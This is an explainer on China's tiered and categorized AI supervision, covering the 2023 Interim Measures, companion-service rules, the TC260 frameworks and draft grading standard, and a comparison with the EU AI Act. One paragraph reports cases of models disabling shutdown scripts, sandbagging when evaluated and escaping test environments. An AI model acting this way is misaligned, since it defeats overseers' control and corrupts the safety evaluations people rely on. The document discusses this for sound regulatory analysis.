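# China's principle of tiered and categorized supervision of AI

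## What does the principle say, and what does binding law make of it?

Tiered and categorized supervision (分类分级监管) is a Chinese policy principle under which regulators sort artificial intelligence by type, rank it by how serious its risks are, and fit their supervision to both. China had no national AI law as of early November 2026, so whatever legal force the principle has comes from narrower rules issued by ministries and agencies. The main agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and generative AI.

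Categorization (分类) means sorting AI applications by kind. For example, education authorities would naturally oversee an app that tutors schoolchildren, and financial regulators would oversee one that screens loan applicants. This sorting does not determine which app is more dangerous.

Grading (分级) means ranking AI systems by risk. For example, a hospital might use one program to book appointments and another to read scans for tumours. A booking mistake wastes a patient's afternoon, while a missed tumour may be fatal, so a regulator who grades by risk will set stricter requirements for the program that reads scans.

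A regulator can list many categories without ranking them into tiers, and much of China's binding AI law so far appears to do this.

### The two texts of 2023

The binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other authorities issued on 10 July and which took effect on 15 August. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) describe Chinese AI regulation as a series of departmental rules and lesser normative documents under the general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, so providers must obey them, but they rank below the acts of the legislature and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

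Article 3 of the CAC's *Interim Measures* (2023) commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, encouraging innovation in generative AI, and applying supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) as well as tiered and categorized. Chinese officials use "inclusive and prudent" for new industries that they want to let grow before regulating them strictly. Alongside that phrase, grading is as much a reason to leave low-risk services alone as to regulate dangerous ones strictly. English readers can easily miss the term "tiered and categorized" because translators render it differently. The unofficial version by China Law Translate has "graded management by category", and another English text has "classification and grading".

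The Measures do not define any level of risk. Article 22, which contains the definitions, covers only generative AI technology, its providers and its users. In an official Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the authorities presented tiered and categorized supervision as their method of supervising, but then only repeated the wording of the articles. The AI Safety Governance Framework and a draft national standard from the standards committee TC260 do set out risk levels, but neither is binding.

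Article 16 of the Interim Measures directs the competent national authorities to write "rules or guidelines" for tiered and categorized supervision, suited to the technology and to its uses in particular industries. It sets no deadline, and a guideline need not be binding. The Ministry of Education, for example, co-signed the Measures, but three years later Guo and Feng (2026), in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, found no uniform national rules for categorizing and grading AI in basic education. Local standards differed widely, and some schools avoided the risk by banning AI products outright. The education authorities did have a binding classification of online information harmful to minors, which eight departments had issued and which took effect in March 2026, but it classifies content and doesn't help a school decide whether to admit a marking program or an adaptive tutor.

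The other 2023 text is a diplomatic one, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced on 18 October in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) sets out what China "would like to suggest" to other countries, including "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and "tiered and category-based management". The Initiative imposes no duties on providers in China. Unlike Article 3, however, it mentions grading alongside testing, which suggests that a system's grade should rest on an assessment of the system. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses 管理 (management) where the Interim Measures use 监管 (supervision), perhaps because the looser word better suits an appeal to foreign governments.

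### Older schemes for networks, data and algorithms

The idea predates both texts. Chinese authorities were already grading computer systems in the 2000s under the multi-level protection scheme for cybersecurity (等级保护), which has five levels. An operator assigns its system a level based on the harm that would result if the system failed or an intruder damaged it. The levels range from harm to the interests of individuals and organisations up to exceptionally grave harm to national security, and the security duties increase with each level.

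Article 21 of the Data Security Law of 2021 extended the approach to data and combined categorization with grading. It ranks data by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak, tampering or misuse would cause. "Important data" receive stronger protection, and "core data", which bear on national security and the lifelines of the economy, receive even stricter protection. Regions and departments draw up detailed catalogues of important data for their fields, much as Article 16 of the Interim Measures leaves AI to the authorities for each industry. Article 6 of the Interim Measures keeps the older usage when it encourages the opening of public data by type and grade.

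In 2022, CAC-led rules extended the principle to the recommendation algorithms behind news feeds, search rankings and online shops. Article 23 provides for grading the companies that run these systems according to their power to shape public opinion or mobilise people, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data, and the degree of interference with users' behaviour. It does not set the number of grades or the weight of each factor, but two of the factors, influence on opinion and number of users, now serve as thresholds in binding rules on AI.

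### What already changes a provider's duties

To work out its duties under the Interim Measures, a company with a generative AI product must first identify who will use the product. The Measures do not assign risk grades.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A bank that gives its own staff a drafting assistant has no obligations under the Measures, but they apply once it offers the same assistant to its customers. Whether the public can use a service is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do. An internal tool that ranks job applicants may harm people who never use it, yet it is exempt from the Measures, though other laws, such as the one on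 personal information, still apply. Article 2 also distinguishes by field, since any separate state provisions on using generative AI for news, film or artistic work govern those uses.

All providers of services offered to the public share a set of duties that don't depend on a risk grade. They must train on lawfully obtained data, label generated images and video, stop and report illegal content, handle complaints, and guard against over-reliance by minors.

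Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The Interim Measures do not define the phrase, but the CAC and the police had used it in their 2018 provisions on security assessment. Those provisions covered forums, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and other services that give the public a channel for expression or can move people to act together. A general chatbot open to the public fits that description fairly easily.

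This threshold is the closest the Interim Measures come to a risk grade. But it sorts services into only two levels and covers only one kind of risk, influence over what large numbers of people think and do. Giving bad medical advice does not by itself put a service over the threshold.

In practice the procedure has two tracks, which the CAC explains in its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Generative AI services complete a filing (备案) with the national CAC. An application or function that directly calls a model already on file, through a programming interface or otherwise, instead goes through a lighter procedure, registration (登记), with the local cyberspace office. The word "registration" does not appear in the Interim Measures; this track is an administrative addition to Article 17.

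By 31 October 2026 the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications or functions, including 133 filings and 224 registrations from September and October. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so in ten months filings grew by about two thirds while registrations more than doubled. Faster growth in registrations is what one would expect if more firms are building on other companies' models. A live application must show its users, in a prominent place or on its product page, which model it runs on and under what number. A service can be filed more than once. In November 2026 the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported that Apple's generative AI service had completed filing for two added settings, tablets and laptops.

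The split saves effort because the regulator need not re-examine a model for every application built on it, but it is a crude measure of risk. Suppose Article 17 covers both a service that gives legal advice using someone else's filed model and a service that writes advertising jingles using a model its owner trained. The legal service need only register, while the jingle service must go through the full filing. The requirement depends on where the model came from and does not account for possible harm to users.

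### Companion services, the newest category

The latest binding rules to adopt the principle concern AI that plays a friend, a partner or a relative. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025. It issued the final interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, jointly with the state planning commission, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July and are departmental rules, like those of 2023. Article 3 again prescribes inclusive, prudent, tiered and categorized supervision, as the full Japanese translation by City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows. Again, no article defines a set of risk levels.

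The measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, and educational and research services are excluded, so long as they involve no such interaction. The regulators narrowed the scope after the CAC's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), whose scope article covered emotional interaction in general, without the word "sustained" or the list of exclusions. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats "sustained" as the dividing line, which excludes a single conversation with a customer-service bot but clearly covers long-term emotional companionship.

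A provider inside the line takes on duties that an ordinary chatbot does not have:

- It may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and it needs a guardian's consent before offering any other companion service to a child under 14.
- It must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation.
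- If a user is plainly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a heavy financial loss, it must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- It may not train models on sensitive personal information from the conversations without the user's separate consent, unless the law provides otherwise.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the new measures supplement the earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and providers must still comply with all of them.

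Article 22, on security assessments, contains something like grading. A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches the service or adds companion functions, when new technology changes the service substantially, when the service reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it may endanger national security or the public interest. Because launch alone triggers an assessment, small services must be assessed too. The user thresholds presumably ensure that a service is assessed again once it has grown. Article 9 also grades obligations, though more vaguely, by requiring providers to have staff and technical measures for managing content that suit the type and size of the service and the character of its users.

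The penalties for companion services are stiffer than those in the 2023 generative AI rules, though still small for a large company. The seven authorities behind the 2023 rules dropped the draft's fines from the final text, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). They relied on existing statutes, warnings and orders to suspend a service. For companion services, where no statute sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

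A companion product may also face a graded procedure under the trial measures on AI ethics review that ten departments issued in the spring of 2026. Developers review most projects within the measures' scope themselves, but projects on a short official list also need a review by outside experts. The list includes systems that join human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and Duan and colleagues think companion AI may well qualify. They add that a developer can skip the expert review if a filing or approval procedure already makes ethics a condition.

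In a *Legal Daily* (法治日报) commentary, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), Chen Zihan writes that Chinese rules first addressed data and algorithms, then content, and now relationships between people and machines. On that account, China regulates AI by adding categories as new kinds of harm become apparent. This approach is quick and lets the regulator write duties suited to each category, such as the two-hour reminder, which would make no sense for a translation tool.

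Categorizing AI by type of service is weak at the edges of each category. Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, asks whether such a boundary can hold when general chatbots such as ChatGPT also foster emotional dependence. The objection is a good one, because a lonely user can make a companion out of a work assistant, and the risk then arises in a product whose provider never meant to offer companionship. Within the category, Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, fault the measures for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable users, and propose adding mental condition, together with a risk evaluation in advance. The special protections in the measures do depend on age, so a depressed forty-year-old gets the general safeguards, including the emergency ones, but no protected status.

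When the rules on anthropomorphic AI interaction services took effect, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo Qian (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, that regulators still had to refine their supervisory measures and that supporting standards were still to come.

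## How is the risk of an AI application graded, and what follows from the grade?

The Interim Measures do not define risk levels, so a company that wants to grade its product has to use the non-binding documents of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In July 2026 it released a draft national standard with a procedure for grading AI applications.

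### From types of risk to levels of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (9 September 2024) mostly lists the risks of AI and ways to prevent them. The committee divided the risks into those inherent in the technology, such as bias from poor training data, and those that arise when people use it, which range from leaked business secrets to help with building chemical weapons. In a single paragraph on grading, it called for classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and for testing them according to their risk level, but it did not list any levels.

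In the same paragraph, TC260 proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. It gave no figure for the threshold. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) noted that China already had a filing procedure for large models. That procedure, however, applies to services for the public that can sway opinion, so a company can use a very powerful model internally without filing it. A capability threshold would cover such a model.

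Framework 2.0 introduced the risk levels on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards bodies that follow Chinese standards, lists five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC adds that version 1.0 included only the idea of grading AI systems, while version 2.0 grades risks. The difference matters because one system can pose several risks, some more serious than others. For example, a navigation app may pose a slight risk of leaking addresses and a much larger risk of sending lorries over a weak bridge.

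TC260 grades by three dimensions:

- **Application scenario** is the setting in which people use the AI and what they use it for. A language model that drafts restaurant menus can do little harm, but the same model drafting prison sentences can do a great deal.
- **Level of intelligence** covers how capable the system is and how far it acts on its own. A more autonomous system leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake.
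- **Scale of application** is how widely people use it. A fault in a popular system reaches many people at once, and they may have no other service to turn to.

In English translations, the upper four levels resemble the grades that Chinese law has long used for accidents: general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. For workplace accidents, the State Council tied those grades to numbers: three deaths make an accident relatively serious, ten make it major and thirty make it extraordinarily major. Grading an AI application requires estimating harm that has not happened yet, often for a product with no track record, rather than counting victims after an accident.

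The official announcement described the work on the new scale only as "exploring risk grading methods", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it to their fields. Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

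### Framework 3.0 and the problem of agents

新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. State media presented grading as one of the framework's main themes. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that the framework puts more emphasis than before on categorizing and grading risks and on matching measures to the level of risk.

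TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes the same three dimensions in a governing principle, which is to grade risks by scenario, level of intelligence, scale "and other" dimensions (等维度), then match the response to the grade. The words "and other" leave room for sector regulators to add their own criteria.

The larger change concerns AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software. The Framework now has a separate appendix on managing their risks, which is nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with three pages for the grading principles. TC260 also lists four groups of agent risk. An agent may misuse an identity or permission, make errors in planning, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a false or poisoned memory.

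Agents are hard to grade because their risk depends heavily on what their owner lets them do. Suppose a shop's assistant recommends refunds to a clerk, and the shop then lets it pay the refunds itself. The scenario and the number of customers are unchanged, and the underlying model may be too, but a single malicious instruction can now cost the shop money before anyone notices. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng similarly explained the new emphasis by saying that what agents do in virtual space now spills over into the physical world.

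Grading is also difficult because test results can be unreliable. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being evaluated. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get better scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. An evaluator who relies on test results will grade a model too low if it hides its abilities, and more capable models are presumably better at hiding them.

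Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told CCTV, as 央广网 reported, that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

### The draft grading standard, step by step

TC260's secretariat issued the draft standard on 15 July 2026, two months before Framework 3.0. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) lists it as a draft for comments. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, provides the most detailed account in English.

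Under the draft, developers and operators grade the application. They first categorize it by scenario, task and intelligence. Scenarios include finance, health care and education. China Briefing gives content generation, decision support and autonomous control as examples of tasks. Intelligence means the application's capability and autonomy. This categorization helps the company identify which risks it needs to consider.

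An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. To set the grade, the company weighs the probability and severity of harm. Risk managers often combine the two in a grid, which can put a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance on the same level. The draft has five levels, which China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. These appear to be the same levels as in Framework 2.0, translated differently.

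The application as a whole then takes the highest and strictest level that applies. Presumably its worst risk sets its grade, so a company cannot offset a serious risk with low risks elsewhere. But the overall grade carries little information, because an application with one major risk gets the same grade as one with five.

Scale of use is one of the Framework's three dimensions but not one of the draft's three headings. It can still affect the grade through probability or severity, but the result then depends on whether a company counts the harm to one user or to all of them.

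A company that grades its own product also has a reason to grade it low. Operators also grade their own systems under the older multi-level protection scheme for cybersecurity, but from level two upwards they must file the grade with the police, who can tell them to correct it. 央广网 reported that Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to CCTV a system for AI that combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Such checks would make the grades more credible, provided the checkers had the tests Wang says are missing.

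Comments on the draft standard were probably due by 13 September 2026, although China Briefing and the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert both give the year as 2027. Chinese committees commonly allow 60 days for comments on a draft national standard, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026. China Briefing accepts the later date and infers from the unusual 14-month window that the committee expects a lot of input from industry. If the 2026 date is right, the consultation closed the day before TC260 published Framework 3.0, and a final standard could come much sooner than a 2027 deadline would suggest.

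### An illustration: a medical triage assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them how soon to see a doctor. All the figures and grades in this example are invented.

One clinic uses the assistant for 15,000 patients a year. In one case in 10,000, it wrongly tells someone with an urgent condition to wait, so the clinic can expect about three such errors every two years. A nurse reads each recommendation and may catch some of the errors.

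The company then offers the same assistant as a phone app. Five million people each use it four times a year, resulting in 20 million consultations and about 2,000 dangerous errors. Each patient faces the same chance of bad advice as before, but the total harm is more than a thousand times larger. No nurse checks the advice, and a faulty update could mislead patients across the country at once.

A company following the draft might grade the two uses like this:

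| Risk domain | Example | One clinic | Millions of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker shuts the service down | Low | Relatively serious |
| Information | Health records leak | General | Major |
| Physical world | An urgent case gets care too late | Relatively serious | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | People trust the app over their doctor | Low | Relatively serious |
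| Ethics | The advice is worse for some groups | General | Relatively serious |
| **Whole application** | | **Relatively serious** | **Major** |

In the clinic, the overall grade depends only on the danger of delayed care. The national app has two major risks, so better encryption would not lower its grade unless the company also reduced medical errors.

The result depends on how the company reads "severity". If it means the worst that can happen to one patient, the severity is death in both cases, the probability per consultation is the same, and the clinic and the national app could receive the same grade for physical harm. The Framework avoids this by treating scale as a separate dimension. It would help if the final standard specified which reading is right, because most consumer AI products grow this way, adding many users with little change to the software.

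An application may also need to be graded again as it grows. China Briefing expects dynamic reassessment to make grading a continuing process. The user thresholds in the binding rules on companion services already work as triggers for reassessment.

### Other scales

Companies may have to work with several scales at once. In July 2026, the industry ministry approved an industry standard on AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, which takes effect on 1 November. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, led the drafting. The standard has four levels of risk rather than five. In the examples that Yicai reported, a small financial loss or slight damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, and a risk is severe if it would halt the organisation's key business or leak its key data. Those examples concern harm to organisations.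 A triage error that kills a patient might cost the app's maker very little, so a company that looked only at its own losses could call the risk low.

The same institute and 新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, published a guide in June 2026 that grades assistant agents from L1 to L5. Higher levels mean stronger protection, from basic protection at L1 to the ability to withstand advanced and persistent attacks at L5. Buyers are supposed to judge the risk of their own setting and choose an agent with enough protection. Under the guide, an agent's advice in health care may not replace a licensed doctor, and the provider must keep patients' data strictly isolated.

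| Scheme | What gets the grade | Levels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 | Risk of AI | Five, from low to extremely serious | Guidance |
| Draft grading standard | Risk of an AI application | Five, from low to extraordinarily major | Draft of a recommended standard |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | Risks a company finds in its AI system | Four, from low to severe | Recommended industry standard |
| Guide for assistant agents | Strength of an agent's protection | Five, L1 to L5 | Voluntary guide |

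Risk and protection are both worth grading, and the agent guide would work well alongside the draft standard because an application with a major risk would call for a strongly protected agent. But someone would have to write the rule that connects the two scales, and a buyer who hears that a product is "level five" needs to ask whether the level refers to risk or protection.

### What a grade changes in law

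For now, a grade on TC260's scale does not by itself create any legal duty. According to China Briefing, even the final standard would probably be a recommended one, as national standards of this type usually are. The public triage app would have to meet the Interim Measures whatever its grade, because it offers generative AI to the public. If the drug regulator treated it as a medical device, the app would also fall into one of three binding risk classes, and companies need official approval before selling devices in the upper two. Health care rules thus already tie duties to risk grades, which general AI rules do not.

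A voluntary grade can still have consequences. Wen told CCTV that although the Framework is not mandatory law, regulators can measure a company against it. China Briefing notes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding statutes, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. After an accident, a company that had graded its product low without good reason would have trouble defending that grade. China Briefing also expects state-owned enterprises to ask bidders to conform to the Framework before any law requires it.

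Sector regulators offer the most direct route to legal force. In July 2026 TC260 called for participants to draft AI security documents for finance, health care and broadcasting. These could specify, for example, that a triage tool at the major level needs a doctor's supervision, but they would remain guidance until a ministry wrote them into its rules. Sheehan and Singer predicted in 2025 that China would turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States was likely to do with comparable guidance from its standards institute. The draft on grading came quickly, ten months after Framework 2.0, but it has not yet produced a binding requirement.

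In 2022, before TC260 had published any version of the Framework, Shenzhen and Shanghai passed binding local legislation that treats AI applications differently according to their risk. Shenzhen's regulation on promoting the AI industry provides for assessment in advance and risk warnings for high-risk applications. For medium- and low-risk applications, it relies on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Shanghai's regulation treats medium and low risk the same way, but puts high-risk products and services on a list and subjects them to a compliance review.

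The cities' tiers do not correspond to the national scale. A company that grades its triage assistant as relatively serious, the middle of TC260's five levels, cannot tell from that grade whether Shenzhen would consider the assistant high-risk. If Shenzhen did, it would assess the assistant before launch. Otherwise, the authorities would examine it only after something had gone wrong.

Xiamen and Hangzhou released draft regulations on promoting the AI industry for comment in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin (人工智能月刊). The bulletin also reports that the state planning commission spoke that month of speeding up work on a national AI law. Such a law could decide nationwide which of the five levels counts as high risk.

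## How does it differ from the risk tiers of the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is a single statute, binding in every member state, and most of its duties depend on a risk tier. China's five levels are not binding. The EU Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding ones.

### Four tiers and a separate track for models

The European Commission sorts AI systems under the Act into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

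Article 5 prohibits particular practices that pose unacceptable risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, includes bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that sells a general image generator also breaks these new bans if users can readily make such images with it and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

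Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a minor task, but not if it profiles people.

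Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider certifies its own compliance.

Article 50 imposes transparency duties, mainly for chatbots and AI that generates content. All other systems count as minimal risk and carry no duties tied to their tier. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. Providers of these systems must still help their staff build knowledge of AI, but since July 2026 they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

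Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure.

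Unlike the EU AI Act, TC260's 2024 proposal for a capability threshold did not specify an amount of training computation. The EU's figure is easy to check but only a rough measure of danger, because a developer with a more efficient training method can reach the same capabilities with less computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

### What applies now

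The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, attributes a heavier than expected compliance burden to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. The table compares the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the original dates.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendments |
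|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

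Some systems will be exempt for much longer than these dates suggest. Under the amended Article 111 of the AI Act (EUR-Lex), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could install a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

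Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher figure applies. China's fines for companion services are far smaller.

### Five points of comparison

| | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Tiers in a binding statute | Principle in binding rules, five levels in guidance and a draft standard |
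| Who assigns the tier | Legislators list the uses, and the provider checks its product against the list | Under the draft standard, the company estimates the risk |
| What is graded | A system's intended purpose, or a model's capabilities | An application, by scenario, intelligence and (in the Framework) scale |
| Which harms count most | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | In the Interim Measures' filing threshold, influence on public opinion; in the draft standard, five risk domains |
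| What a tier triggers | A ban, safety duties, disclosure or nothing | No legal duty from a level; assessment and filing from the public-opinion threshold |

In both systems a company usually classifies its own product, but an EU provider has less to judge. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider must first establish whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. It can then look for that purpose in the Act's lists. A company following the Chinese draft has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, so two honest companies could easily reach different answers.

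The EU's lists are easier to enforce, but they leave out differences that matter to TC260. The medical triage assistant in the earlier example got a higher grade as a national app than as a tool for a single clinic. In the EU it would probably be high-risk as a medical device in both cases, because the number of patients is not part of the test.

Greater autonomy does not usually change a system's EU tier either. The European Commission says that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules for systems and models cover them. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy when deciding whether the model has systemic risk. The shop assistant described earlier might get a higher grade in China once it could pay refunds itself, but paying refunds is not a listed high-risk use in the EU. This looks like a weakness in the EU scheme. The Commission reviews Annex III every year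 and could close some of these gaps by adding uses to it, without a new statute.

The two systems also restrict different parties. The EU's bans on social scoring and live facial recognition restrict governments, whereas the Interim Measures regulate those who offer generative AI to the public. TC260's draft covers unfair treatment under ethics, but it is a voluntary standard, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program cannot enforce it. Even the highest Chinese level does not amount to a ban. China puts its prohibitions in the rules for particular services, such as the ban on offering virtual partners to minors.

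### A CV-screening tool inside one company

Suppose an employer builds a program that scores job applications and shows its recruiters the five best candidates. Nobody outside the company uses the program.

In the EU this tool is high-risk, because Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. Using it only internally doesn't exempt it, since a company that builds a system for its own use counts as its provider. The European Commission's *Employment* includes a very similar ranking tool among its examples, which appear to come from draft guidelines. The Commission considers that tool high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Tools that schedule interviews or only organise CVs into a searchable database are exempt.

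The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so for now the employer mostly has to follow data protection and discrimination law. But if the program were also used to infer candidates' emotions from video interviews, it would probably fall under the existing ban on inferring emotions at work.

In China, the Interim Measures do not cover the tool because the employer does not offer it to the public. A program that only produces scores may also not count as generative AI. The employer could grade the tool under TC260's draft, but no law requires this.

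Other Chinese laws still apply. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, automated decisions must be transparent and fair, and the employer must assess the effects on personal information before using the tool. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far above those in the rules on companion services. The Employment Promotion Law also forbids discrimination in hiring on grounds such as sex and ethnicity.

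The exemption from the Interim Measures would be less certain if the employer put a chatbot on its website to interview applicants, because members of the public would then be using the service.

### A chatbot open to the public

Now suppose a company trains its own language model and offers a general chatbot based on it in both markets.

In the EU, the chatbot falls into the transparency tier. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the company must tell users from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark the chatbot's output, including text but not source code, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. It does not have to submit the chatbot to a regulator before launch.

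As the maker of the model, the company must also document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and manage that risk. A start-up that builds its chatbot on another company's model would generally not have these duties. Because the company in this example makes both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office supervises the chatbot, a task that otherwise falls mainly to national authorities.

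In China, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC, while the start-up might need only to register.

An employer that uses the chatbot to rank job applicants may move it into a higher EU tier and, by changing its intended purpose, may itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25 (EUR-Lex), the chatbot's original provider must then share documentation and explain known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In China, this internal use would not require a filing.

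### Is China less restrictive?

Two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* presented them as a lighter approach than Western regulation. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, Gong (2023) quoted the views of Yin Ximing, an assistant professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who said that some Western countries preferred strong supervision based on clear risk grades. Yin said the Measures "similarly" used grading, but he argued that China's registration system (presumably he meant filing) did not restrict innovation as long as companies upheld trust and safety.

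The CV-screening example gives Yin's argument some support because China has no AI-specific procedure for such a tool, while the EU will eventually require risk management, logs and human oversight. The practical difference is small until December 2027, however.

The claim is wrong for public chatbots. In practice, "filing" has worked more like a permit than a notice that a company sends after launching a product. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but kept most of the public on a waiting list until 31 August, the day after Gong's article appeared, when Baidu and several other companies had obtained clearance. The EU does not require this kind of clearance for chatbots, although the Act's fines are much larger.

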